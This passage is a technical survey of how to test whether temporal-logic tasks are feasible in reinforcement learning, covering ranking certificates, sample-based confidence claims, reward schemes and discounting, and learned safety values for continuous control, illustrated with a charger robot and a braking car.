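for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, where $s'$ is the next state under the policy. The rank drops by at least $\varepsilon$ on average at every step and can't go below zero, so the run must almost surely reach the target. In a finite model a certificate exists exactly when the policy reaches the target almost surely from every state.

In the charger example, the policy that always chooses "long" has a certificate for reaching the charger, c, if the states i and pit are left out. The robot can't be sure of reaching the charger from either of them, and one such state rules out a certificate for the whole model. For the other three states, the expected number of steps to the charger works as a rank. It is 0 at c, 2 at s1 and 3 at s0, and each step before the charger lowers it by exactly 1 on average. Because the robot always returns from the charger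 to s0, the certificate also proves that the robot will keep coming back to the charger forever.

Akshay and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge, no algorithm can learn a certificate, or check a proposed one, from a number of samples that depends only on the size of the model and the error probability. Their example has three states, and the only way into the target is a transition of probability $\varepsilon$ from a state where the agent otherwise stays put. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the agent starts next to the target, an algorithm needs 2,995 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing that transition. The charger loop is similar, except that its rare event is a fall rather than a success.

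The part about checking is convincing. The ranks 2, 1 and 0 form a valid certificate if $\varepsilon$ is positive and an invalid one if it is zero, and no fixed number of samples can separate the two cases. The proof about learning has a gap. It relies on the claim that no algorithm can output a correct certificate before seeing the rare transition. But by the paper's own definition, these same ranks are correct for every positive $\varepsilon$, so an algorithm could output them without taking a sample, unless it also had to state how fast the rank falls. The argument can be repaired with two environments. In the first, one state leads by a rare transition to a second state, which leads by another rare transition to the target. The other environment reverses the order of the two states. A correct certificate must rank the state farther from the target higher, so an algorithm that has seen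 neither transition can only guess which state that is.

With a known $p_{\min}$, Akshay and colleagues obtain a positive result. Their method estimates the model, computes the expected number of steps to the target in the estimate, and uses this as the certificate. Let $B$ be the largest of these expected times, and let $\eta$ be the sum of all errors in the estimated transition probabilities. The certificate is valid in the real model if

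$$\eta < \frac{1}{B},$$

because the errors can raise the expected next rank by at most $B\eta$, which still leaves an average drop of at least $1 - B\eta$. For the robot on the long way $B = 3$, so the condition tolerates a total error of up to one third. If "go" really succeeds with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, the total error is 0.2 and the condition guarantees a drop of 0.4. The actual drop at s1 is 0.8. In fact these ranks remain valid for any positive success probability, though the condition only covers those between one third and two thirds.

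Guaranteeing the condition in advance requires an estimate accurate to about $(p_{\min}/2)^D/D$, where $D$ is the number of steps on the shortest route to the target from the state farthest from it. The number of samples in the guarantee therefore grows exponentially with $D$, and it is not known whether this growth is necessary. The theorem also assumes that the policy reaches the target almost surely from every state, which is what the certificate is supposed to prove. The tester can check this assumption on the learned graph, because an estimate that accurate includes every real transition and observed frequencies never include an impossible one.

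Akshay and colleagues tested the condition on seven models. The last column shows the smallest average drop at any state of the real model. The certificate holds only if this drop is positive.

| Model | Total error $\eta$ | Largest expected time $B$ | Guaranteed drop $1-B\eta$ | Smallest actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, every forward step 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
| Cycle with one 0.01 bottleneck | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
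| Cycle, every forward step 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Nearly acyclic model | 0.010 | 3.132 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Grid | 0.010 | 5.001 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| River-swimming chain | 0.010 | 15.695 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| Sparse model with 100 states | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

The certificate held in all seven cases, although the sufficient condition failed in three. The condition multiplies the total error by the longest expected time anywhere in the model, so one slow state can make it fail even if the errors occur elsewhere. The experiment supports the claim that the condition is stricter than necessary, but it is a mild test. Akshay and colleagues produced each "real" model by slightly perturbing the learned one, so they didn't test the certificates against the errors of an actual sampling run. Despite the seven favourable cases, a negative value of $1-B\eta$ still leaves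 open whether a certificate holds in the real model.

### What a tester may claim

Some conclusions need no assumption about rare transitions, depending on what a finite recording can confirm or refute. For F *goal*, if a policy reaches the goal within a fixed number of steps on 720 of 1,000 runs, its true satisfaction probability is at least 0.68 with 95% confidence, so any lower threshold is feasible. Such samples can't prove that a higher threshold is infeasible, because there may be a better route that the robot hasn't found.

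For G *safe*, finite samples can show that the best satisfaction probability is below a given threshold, but not that the task can be satisfied with certainty. The best probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps is an upper bound on the best probability of staying safe forever, and a learner can estimate this bound because the task with a deadline is finitary. In the charger loop with $p = 0.001$, about 7 of 1,000 runs from s0 survive 10,000 steps. The robot has no other action, so the tester can conclude with 95% confidence, without knowing $p$, that the satisfaction probability is below 0.05. If $p$ were zero, all the runs would survive, but the tester could never conclude from them that the loop is safe forever. For G F *home*, finite samples alone support neither kind of conclusion.

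A tester that knows the transition graph or $p_{\min}$ can give both positive and negative answers, provided it calculates the confidence level correctly. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier methods don't. These methods compute a 95% interval for each probability and take more samples if the result is still too vague. Each interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but these methods use the intervals themselves to decide when to stop. Kueffner and colleagues prove that for the usual kinds of interval, at small enough error probabilities, there are true values that the interval will almost surely exclude at some point if the tester keeps sampling. If the tester stops at that point, it reports a false result at a nominal 95% confidence.

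One remedy is to divide the allowed error among the looks, as Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger did. If look $i$ gets a share proportional to $1/i^2$, a total of 5% might be split into 3.0% for the first look, 0.76% for the second, 0.34% for the third, and so on. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all contain the true value, however many the tester computes. The tester can check after every sample and stop at any time. In their evaluation, their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

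A complete claim gives the assumption, the starting state, the standard of success and the confidence. If the tester of the charger loop fixes the number of tries in advance and sees no falls in 3,688 tries each of "short" and "return", the tester can say, "If every possible transition has probability at least 0.001, then with 95% confidence the robot can satisfy the task from s0 with probability one." Without the assumption about transition probabilities, the same results support only a claim about a limited number of trips. For instance, if $p$ is below 0.001, the robot completes its next 50 trips with probability at least 0.95.

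## What learned rewards and values say about feasibility

Most reinforcement learning methods are model-free, meaning they don't estimate the transition probabilities. A model-free method tries actions, collects rewards, and learns how much future reward each action tends to bring. Q-learning, the standard example, keeps these values in a table and eventually chooses the action with the highest value in each state. To apply it to an LTL task, a designer runs the automaton alongside the environment and rewards the agent for visiting accepting states. Training produces a policy and a table of values, but neither reliably shows whether the task is feasible.

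Both depend on the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward 50 steps away counts for about half of one per cent of its size. Whether a run satisfies G F *charger* depends only on the distant future, where discounting shrinks rewards the most.

### The charger robot at two discounts

Suppose the charger robot earns a reward of 1 each time it arrives at c. Let $a$ be the expected discounted reward for its next arrival, counted from s0. After arriving, the robot needs one step to return to s0, so the value of s0 is

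$$V = a\,(1 + \gamma^2 V), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V = \frac{a}{1 - a\gamma^2}.$$

For "short", $a = 0.9$. For "long", the robot first takes a step to s1 and then needs a random number of attempts, so $a = \gamma/(2-\gamma)$.

| Discount $\gamma$ | Value of always taking "short" | Value of always taking "long" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.32 | 2.43 |
| 0.99 | 7.63 | 24.9 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy with the highest reward takes "short" and eventually falls into the pit, so its satisfaction probability is 0, although 0.8 was achievable from i. Q-learning can converge perfectly here and still return the wrong policy, because the fault is in the reward. The preferred action changes at $\gamma = 18/19$ (about 0.947), where the two values of $a$ are equal.

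Raising the discount to 0.99 therefore solves the problem in this model, but only because the pit is fairly likely. If "short" ends in the pit with probability $\varepsilon$, the robot prefers "long" only when

$$1-\gamma < \frac{\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the discount must exceed about 0.9995. At 0.99, "short" would be worth 47.8 and "long" still 24.9. A designer can't know which discount is high enough without knowing the probability of the rarest fall. The same obstacle limited the tests from samples.

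### What the usual theorem promises

Papers on this approach typically prove a theorem like the one that *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) proves for its own reward. Suppose some deterministic memoryless policy on the product satisfies the formula. Then there is a discount factor $\gamma^* < 1$ such that, for every $\gamma$ between $\gamma^*$ and 1, any algorithm that maximises the expected discounted reward finds a policy that satisfies the formula.

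The proof compares the value of a policy that fails the task with the value of one that satisfies it as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The failing policy eventually stops collecting rewards, so its expected total stays below a fixed number even without discounting. The satisfying policy keeps collecting rewards forever, so its value grows without limit and exceeds the failing policy's value once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. In the charger example, the value of "short" from s0 is at most 9, while the value of "long" is roughly $1/(4(1-\gamma))$.

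This theorem assumes that a satisfying policy exists. If none does, the algorithm still maximises its reward and returns a policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. A robot on a 10 by 10 grid had to visit one target, keep returning to a second target and to a user, and never hit an obstacle. When its movements were exact, the learned policy satisfied the task with probability 1. When the robot instead took a random other action one time in five, every trip between the second target and the user carried some risk of a collision, so the product had no accepting end component and the best satisfaction probability was 0. Q-learning still returned a policy after 800,000 episodes, which took about two hours.

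Hasanbeig and colleagues count this as an advantage, since their method finds the policy "closest" to satisfying the formula, meaning the one whose runs meet the most accepting sets. That policy may well be useful. But they knew the probability was 0 from examining the end components, and a designer with only the learned policy and its reward curve would not have known.

The meaning of "satisfies" also varies between theorems. Oura and colleagues count a policy as satisfying the task if it succeeds with probability above zero. Their theorem therefore allows the learned policy to succeed on 1% of runs even when another policy would succeed on 90%, and they leave maximising the probability to future work. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, assume that some policy succeeds with probability one and claim that their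 method then finds such a policy.

*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) states, without either condition, that any policy that maximises the expected reward "will satisfy the property", although the proof assumes that a satisfying policy exists. The stated theorem fails for the charger robot. For an automaton with a single accepting set, the paper rewards only visits to that set, and its experiments use a discount of 0.9. With these settings, the reward-maximising choice from s0 is "short", although "long" would satisfy the task with probability one. The paper's main scheme rewards every step that ends in an accepting end component, which gives "long" a value of 10 and "short" 6.3. But the designer has to find those components first, which is the hardest part of the feasibility test.

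The theorem could serve as a feasibility test if the designer had an upper bound on $\gamma^*$ that held for every environment in the class. The designer would compute an optimal policy at a discount above the bound and check whether it satisfies the formula. If it didn't, no deterministic memoryless policy on the product would. The formula for the charger's threshold suggests that such a bound requires information like $p_{\min}$. Without a bound, only a positive result is informative. A learned policy that passes an independent check proves that the task is feasible, whatever discount was used to learn it.

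### Rewards that follow the satisfaction probability

Research on reward schemes has mostly tried to make the best-rewarded policy also the most likely to satisfy the task. For each pair of sets in a Rabin automaton, the 2014 scheme of Sadigh and colleagues gives the agent a positive reward in the set that a run must keep visiting, a penalty in the set that it may visit only finitely often, and nothing elsewhere. For the charger task, the penalised set can be the pit, and a penalty of 0.25 per step there is enough to make "long" the better choice even at a discount of 0.9.

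With several pairs, the designer trains one policy per pair and then checks, from the strongly connected components of the resulting Markov chain, whether any of them succeeds with probability one. This check is sound if the designer knows which transitions are possible, but training can miss a solution. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that with several pairs, or with end components that fail the task, the optimal policies may not succeed with probability one even though some policy does. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be sent to the east or west wing of a building, and it can meet only the first pair's condition in the east wing and only the second pair's in the west. Each pair's reward gives the robot no reason to choose well in the wing where that pair's condition can't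 be met. Each trained policy may therefore succeed only half the time, while a policy that handled both wings would always succeed.

Limit-deterministic automata avoid the pairs and the penalties, since their acceptance condition requires only repeated visits to accepting states. But rewarding every visit can make a learner prefer a policy that is less likely to satisfy the task, whatever the discount. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, makes an accepting transition at every step and otherwise never makes one. The first satisfies the task with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. At a discount of 0.99, the first is worth about 9.6 and the second 50, and as the discount approaches 1 the second remains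 about five times as valuable. A discount close enough to 1 guarantees that the learner prefers some chance of success to none, but not that it prefers a high chance to a lower one.

Hahn and colleagues instead reward reaching an artificial sink. Each accepting transition sends the run to the sink with a small probability $1-\zeta$ and otherwise continues as usual. A run that makes infinitely many accepting transitions almost surely reaches the sink, however rare they are, while a run with only $n$ of them reaches it with probability $1-\zeta^n$. For any $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, a deterministic memoryless policy reaches the sink with probability 1 exactly when it satisfies the task with probability 1. For $\zeta$ close enough to 1, every policy that maximises the probability of reaching the sink also maximises the probability of satisfying the task.

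Under this scheme, the charger robot on the long way reaches the sink with probability 1 from s0. On the short way, the probability is

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\zeta)}{1-0.9\,\zeta},$$

which is below 1 for every $\zeta$. "Long" therefore wins whatever $\zeta$ the designer picks, because the scheme doesn't discount time.

In this scheme, the exact value at a state is the best probability of reaching the sink from there. A satisfying run reaches the sink almost surely, and some failing runs reach it too, so the value is never below the best satisfaction probability. If the value at the start is below the required probability, the task is infeasible. A high value, however, does not show that the task is feasible. If the long way is closed and "short" fails with probability 0.001, the value from s0 at $\zeta = 0.99$ is about 0.91, although the satisfaction probability is 0. Given an alternative that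 satisfies the task with probability 0.8, the robot would wrongly choose this loop until $\zeta$ exceeded about 0.996.

The drawback is that rewards become rare. With $\zeta = 0.99$, the robot has to charge 100 times on average before it receives a reward. Hahn, Perez and colleagues show in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* that the agent can instead receive a reward of 1 for every accepting transition until the run enters the sink. This multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, $1/(1-\zeta)$, so their ranking doesn't change, but the total varies a lot from run to run. A third version removes the sink and gives a reward of $\zeta^i$ for an accepting transition that follows $i$ earlier ones, so the discount depends on the number of earlier successes and not on the time between them.

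Bozkurt and colleagues arrived at nearly the same scheme by using two discount factors. An accepting state pays $1-\gamma_B$ and discounts the future by $\gamma_B$, while every other state pays nothing and discounts by $\gamma$. Both factors approach 1, but $\gamma$ does so much faster:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1^-}\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B(\gamma)} = 0.$$

In the limit, the value of a state equals the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy the task from that state, so the learned values can be used to estimate whether a policy exists that meets any given probability threshold. In one experiment, a robot on a small grid had to reach a safe resting place without entering an unsafe cell. The highest probability of success was 0.8 from two of the cells, and after 100,000 episodes their learned values were 0.79 and 0.81.

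The gap between the two factors is essential. With their settings, $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99999$, the charger's value at i is 0.798, close to the true 0.8. If both factors are 0.99, the value is only 0.196. A designer who reads that as a probability would reject a required probability of 0.5, even though the robot can meet it.

The next table compares the schemes on the charger robot, starting from i. The last row gives the true satisfaction probabilities.

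| Scheme | Always "short" | Always "long" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per visit, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 2.39 | 1.75 |
| Reward per visit, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 6.05 | 19.7 |
| Random sink, $\zeta = 0.99$ | 0.066 | 0.8 |
| Two discounts, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.066 | 0.798 |
| Average reward per step | 0 | 0.2 |
| Satisfaction probability | 0 | 0.8 |

Removing the discount does not avoid the difficulty if episodes have limited length, because the episode length then affects which policy scores higher, as the discount did. Hasanbeig and colleagues defend their method against an earlier counterexample partly by noting that it allows a discount of 1. They keep the totals finite by training in episodes of limited length. In episodes of 20 steps from s0, the charger robot's expected number of arrivals is 5.9 if it always takes "short" and 4.9 if it always takes "long". In episodes of 100 steps, the figures are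 8.95 and 24.9.

A discount of 1 also creates a problem for Q-learning. Bozkurt and colleagues note that if every value starts at 1, Q-learning may never lower any of them when end components are present. The upper bound stayed at 1 for the same reason when the charger robot could "wait" at i. The 2018 paper by Hasanbeig and colleagues has the same problem. Alongside Q-learning, it computes the satisfaction probability by value iteration, which requires the transition probabilities. The iteration starts from 1 everywhere except in end components that fail the task and have no exit, so with "wait" available it would give 1 at i instead of 0.8. The paper's claim that the equation has only one solution is wrong in such cases.

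Average reward per step is another natural choice for continuing tasks, in which the agent never restarts. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* applies it to such tasks. The charger robot averages 0.25 arrivals per step on the long way once it is past i, and 0 on the short way, because the pit eventually ends the rewards. A plain average still favours frequent visits. In the ten-step example above, the certain policy averages 0.1 and the gamble 0.5. An exact translation has to give every satisfying run the same average, however rarely it visits an accepting state. Le and co-authors proved in 2024 that a reward with a finite memory of the run can do this, so the policies with the highest average also have the highest probability of satisfying the task.

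### Diagnosing a low score

If the learned policy rarely satisfies the task after training, the task may be infeasible, the discount too low, the exploration too poor, or the automaton wrong. The reward curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes, but each can be checked.

Before looking for a cause, the designer should check that the score reflects how well the learned policy satisfies the task. Many learners sometimes pick random actions to explore, and a score measured during training includes those actions. If the charger robot has learned "long" but picks at random between its two actions on 10% of its visits to s0, it takes "short" on 5% of them and falls on 0.5% of its trips. From s0 it then completes 1,000 trips with probability only 0.7%, although the learned policy would complete them with certainty. The score should therefore be measured with exploration switched off.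 It should also count satisfied runs instead of reward, because at a discount of 0.9 the robot can earn the maximum reward with a satisfaction probability of 0.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong automaton or labels | Feed the automaton a few runs with known verdicts, and look for missing memory | A good run earns no repeated reward, or a bad run does |
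| Infeasible task | Run the graph test on the known or estimated product | The best satisfaction probability is below the requirement |
| Discount too low | Compare the learned policy's discounted reward with that of a policy known to do better on the task | The better policy earns less |
| Poor exploration | Make the same comparison | The better policy earns more, but the learner never found it |

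The order matters, because a wrong automaton invalidates every later check. Besides the labelling errors described earlier, the automaton may store too little information for the reward in use. In an example from Oura and colleagues, a robot in a corridor must keep entering two particular rooms and never enter four others. The automaton has two accepting sets, one for each room. The 2019 method of Hasanbeig and colleagues gives a reward for a set only if the agent hasn't yet visited it in the current round, but it keeps this record outside the product state. The product state is the same whenever the robot stands in the corridor, so a deterministic memoryless policy always chooses the same door, and learning failed even though the task was feasible. Oura and colleagues then added the record of visited sets to the automaton's state, and Q-learning found a policy that alternates between the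 rooms.

The earlier sections give the feasibility check, which uses either a known model or samples. A low learned value doesn't replace that check, even under the random-sink scheme, because the upper bound holds for exact values, and Q-learning's estimates can be too low or too high.

The last two causes both leave the learner with a poor policy for a feasible task. The designer can tell them apart by comparing the learned policy's discounted return with that of a policy that does the task better, perhaps one written by hand or trained on an easier version. In the charger example, the better policy is to always take "long". Suppose the learned policy takes "short". At a discount of 0.9, "long" earns 1.75 from i and the learned policy earns 2.39, so the learner has found the policy with the higher return and the problem is the reward. At 0.99, "long" earns 19.7 and the learned policy earns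 6.05, so the reward is fine and the learner has failed to find the better option. More exploration would not help in the first case, nor would a higher discount in the second.

If no better policy is known, the checks are less conclusive. The designer can cut $1-\gamma$ by a factor of ten, lengthen the episodes to match, and train again. If the satisfaction probability rises, the discount was at least part of the problem. If it doesn't, the threshold may be higher still, as it would be for the charger with a one-in-a-thousand pit. To check exploration, the designer can count how often the agent has visited accepting states. An agent that needs ten correct choices in a row, with four actions available each time, succeeds by random choice about once in a million attempts. The designer can also start some episodes close to an accepting state, or inside a candidate end component, to see whether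 the agent can keep satisfying the task from there. If it can, the remaining problem is getting there from the real start.

### Agents trained for many formulas

Training a new agent for every formula is expensive, so some recent methods train one agent that can follow formulas it hasn't seen before. Learned values then have a second use, which is to choose among different ways of satisfying the same formula. DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate introduced in 2024, works on a limit-deterministic automaton in these steps:

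1. Search the automaton for paths from its current state to a cycle through an accepting state.
2. Write each path as a sequence of subgoals, each with a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid.
3. Use a learned value function to estimate how well the agent could follow each sequence from where it is now.
4. Follow the sequence with the highest value.

The agent trains on many such sequences instead of complete formulas. Suppose a robot's task is to deliver a parcel to either the front desk or the back door and then fetch a receipt from the same place. The automaton contains both routes, but it doesn't show that the back door is locked. The value function can reflect this, because the agent has seen in training how often it gets through similar doors. In that case, the agent goes to the front desk.

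This selection ranks the routes but doesn't test whether any of them is feasible. Even if every route is impossible, one still has the highest estimate, and the agent tries it. A designer could have the agent refuse the task when all the estimates are low, but the estimates depend on the discount and on the sequences the agent saw in training.

Even accurate route values can understate the best satisfaction probability. Suppose the parcel robot enters a lift that takes it to the front or the back of the building with equal probability, and the robot can't cross between the two. Each fixed route then has a value of 0.5, but a policy that waits to see where the lift stops before picking the matching route succeeds every time. The highest route value is therefore a lower bound on the best satisfaction probability, and the two are equal only when the agent gains nothing by waiting to choose.

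How good these agents' scores are on benchmarks such as *SpecRLBench* depends on the highest satisfaction probability any policy can achieve. An agent that satisfies the charger task on 75% of runs is close to optimal if it starts at i, where no policy can exceed 80%. If it starts at s0, where a policy can always complete the task, the same score is 25 percentage points below optimal.

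## Finding the safe states when the state space is continuous

A car that can brake at up to 5 m/s² is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall. It needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. If the wall is 50 metres away, the car can stop with 10 metres to spare. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car hasn't broken any rule yet, but even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

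In a finite model, the graph test finds such lost states by searching backwards from the crash. But the car's distance and speed are real numbers, so there is no finite graph to search. A grid can replace the graph when the state has few dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, the car needs 10,000 grid points, but a robot arm with six joints, each with an angle and a speed, needs $10^{24}$. For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to give each state a number whose sign shows whether the agent can stay safe forever from that state.

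### Feasible sets and the safety value

For the car, let $d$ be the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed. The safety constraint $h(s) \le 0$ then has $h = -d$, which treats the wall as a line that the car must not cross. In symbols, the feasible sets that Yu and colleagues define, first for a policy $\pi$ and then the largest one, are

$$S_f^\pi = \{s : h(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ under } \pi \text{ from } s_0 = s\}, \qquad S_f = \bigcup_\pi S_f^\pi.$$

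A policy that always brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², has the feasible set $d \ge v^2/5$, so it needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The largest feasible set is $d \ge v^2/10$. At 20 m/s and 60 metres, the policy crashes, although one that brakes fully would stop in time.

Nobody can check an infinite future step by step, but checking its worst step is enough. The safety value function of a policy is the worst constraint value on its trajectory, and the optimal one minimises this over policies:

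$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi V_h^\pi(s).$$

A state is in the largest feasible set exactly when $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. For the car, $V_h^* = v^2/10 - d$. At 20 m/s, this value is $-10$ when the car is 50 metres from the line and $+10$ when it is 30 metres away. From 30 metres, even full braking carries the car ten metres past the line.

The worst of all steps is either the present step or the worst of the later ones, so $V_h^\pi(s) = \max\{h(s), V_h^\pi(s')\}$, where $s'$ is the next state. The present value $h(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, so minimising over policies gives

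$$V_h^*(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_a V_h^*(s')\Big\}.$$

This is the Bellman equation of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that grew out of the study of pursuit games. In continuous time it becomes a partial differential equation, which engineers usually solve on a grid.

The equation has too many solutions, because any constant function $C$ satisfies it if $C$ is at least as large as every $h(s)$. The charger robot's "wait" action caused the same problem for upper bounds. Starting from $h$ and applying the equation repeatedly avoids this problem, because after $k$ rounds each state's value is the lowest maximum violation that any policy can achieve over the next $k$ steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the value for the car 30 metres away turns positive at round 21, when the horizon first extends past the crash.

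### The error that discounting introduces

A learner that starts from a random neural network needs an update that converges from any starting guess. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, use a discounted version of the equation that they credit to Fisac and co-authors (2019):

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

Applying the right-hand side to two candidate functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most $\gamma$. The equation therefore has only one solution, which approaches $V_h^*$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

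For $\gamma$ below 1, however, the solution can have the wrong sign. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, apply the same update with only two constraint values, since a continuous measure of violation is often unavailable. Let these be $-1$ for a safe state and $+1$ for a violation, and consider a state from which a violation in $k$ steps is unavoidable. Then $V_0 = 1$ and $V_k = -(1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{k-1}$, which gives

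$$V_k = 2\gamma^k - 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 0.06 six steps before the violation and $-0.04$ seven steps before it, so even an exact solution of the equation would wrongly classify the latter state as safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first such error occurs 69 steps before the violation.

The braking car shows the same error with a continuous constraint. $h$ keeps rising as the car approaches the wall, so the discounted value is an average of $h$ over future steps with weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Early steps, when the car is still far from the wall, pull this average down. The next table gives the shortest distance that counts as safe at 20 m/s, with 0.1-second steps.

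| Discount $\gamma$ | Shortest distance counted as safe |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.8 m |
| 0.99 | 35.0 m |
| 0.999 | 39.5 m |
| no discounting | 40 m |

All three errors understate the danger because the discounted value never exceeds the exact one. Putting the exact value $V_h^*$ into the discounted update gives $(1-\gamma)h(s) + \gamma V_h^*(s)$, which can't exceed $V_h^*(s)$ because $h(s)$ doesn't. Further updates can only lower the result. A positive discounted value, computed exactly, therefore proves that the state is infeasible, but a negative one doesn't establish whether the state is feasible.

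Besides raising the discount, a designer can make violations count for more. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses $-1$ for safe states and $+25$ for violations. The value $k$ steps before an unavoidable violation is then $26\gamma^k - 1$, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ the first mistake occurs 31 steps before the violation instead of seven. The error remains, but it no longer matters for a car that either crashes or stops within three seconds.

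### Other ways to represent the feasible set

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "feasibility function" for any function that is zero or less exactly on a policy's feasible set and that a learner can compute by repeating a contracting update. The exact safety value meets the first condition, but its own update doesn't contract. The discounted safety value meets only the second condition, and two other functions meet both.

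The cost value function is the discounted sum of violations, $\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)$, where $c$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. It is zero exactly when the policy never violates the constraint. Requiring it to stay below a positive limit, rather than equal zero, gives an ordinary limit on expected cost. The constraint decay function is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, and it is zero if there is never a violation.

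Both functions have the right zero set at any discount, but a network has to distinguish zero from very small numbers. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a violation 44 steps away gives a decay value just under 0.01, so a network with errors of 0.01 can't distinguish this state from a feasible one.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more recent operator with a related weakness. It converges like the discounted update and keeps the exact meaning of the sign, so it removes the error in the definition. But its values also shrink towards zero as the horizon grows, and small fitting errors can then flip the sign. The implementation they describe also needs to know the dynamics. Their own method gives up on a single value for the infinite future. It starts from the set $K_0$ of states that are safe now and repeatedly removes states with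 no safe continuation:

$$K_{k+1} = K_k \cap \{s : \text{some action leads to } K_k \text{ with probability one}\}.$$

The set $K_k$ contains the states from which a policy can stay safe for $k$ more steps. Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild continuity conditions, these sets shrink as $k$ grows to exactly the states from which a policy can stay safe forever. A network learns each set from yes-or-no labels, which don't get weaker as the horizon grows.

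With barrier-type functions, the designer proposes a set and shows that some action always keeps the agent inside it, instead of computing the future. The set is often much smaller than it needs to be. For example, an engineer might want a linear rule for the car, $d \ge \tau v$, for speeds up to 20 m/s. At the edge of this set, the distance falls at rate $v$ while full braking lowers $\tau v$ at rate $5\tau$, so braking can keep the car inside the set only if $\tau$ is at least 4 seconds. Even with $\tau$ at 4 seconds, the rule requires 80 metres at 20 m/s, when 40 is enough, and 40 metres at 10 m/s, when 10 is enough.

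| Function | Counts as feasible when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost value | the value is zero | distant violations give tiny values |
| Constraint decay | the value is zero | distant violations give tiny values |
| Exact safety value | the value is zero or less | the update doesn't converge from every starting guess |
| Discounted safety value | the value is zero or less | some infeasible states get negative values |
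| Barrier-type function | the state is in the proposed set | the set may leave out many feasible states |

### Earning reward inside the feasible set

A policy that only minimises the safety value is useless for most tasks, because the car would brake fully and never move again. Yu and colleagues point out that the safest action is necessary only at the boundary of the feasible set, so their method learns one policy that maximises reward subject to $V_h^\pi(s) \le 0$ from starting states inside $S_f$ and minimises $V_h^\pi(s)$ from those outside. Since $S_f$ is unknown in advance, the algorithm gives every state its own penalty weight, and the weights of infeasible states rise to the cap described in the first section.

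If the starting states cover the whole of $S_f$, any policy that meets the constraint from all of them has $S_f$ as its own feasible set. This coverage is hard to achieve in practice. If every training run starts 100 metres from the wall at low speed, the policy can meet the constraint in training without learning what to do 45 metres away at 20 m/s.

The same form can express a hard budget. A designer adds the remaining budget to the state and sets $h$ to the negative of that budget, so a delivery robot with 50 units of energy breaks the rule as soon as it uses more than 50.

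Feasible policy iteration repeatedly evaluates the current policy's reward, identifies the policy's feasible region, and improves the policy by raising reward inside the region and lowering the feasibility function outside it. If it starts with the gentle policy, a car 60 metres away at 20 m/s is outside the region, so the update makes the car brake harder. Once the car has slowed to about 14 m/s, with 40 metres left, gentle braking is enough, so its starting state joins the region. The reward step must choose among actions that keep the car inside the region, so that the region never shrinks.

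Yang and colleagues prove that the region grows monotonically to the largest one and that reward never decreases inside it. They also report no violations on low-dimensional tasks. The proofs assume deterministic dynamics and finitely many states and actions. On continuous states, a neural network approximates each of the three steps, and one poor fit can shrink the region again.

The feasible set also depends on which constraint the algorithm enforces. Yang and colleagues (2026) separate the real-time constraint, which the task sets for all time, from the virtual-time constraint, which the designer builds into training or planning and which usually covers only a few steps. A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the virtual-time constraint now, and endlessly feasible if such a policy will always exist. Both notions apply to a particular policy as well as to a state, which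 gives four kinds of feasible region.

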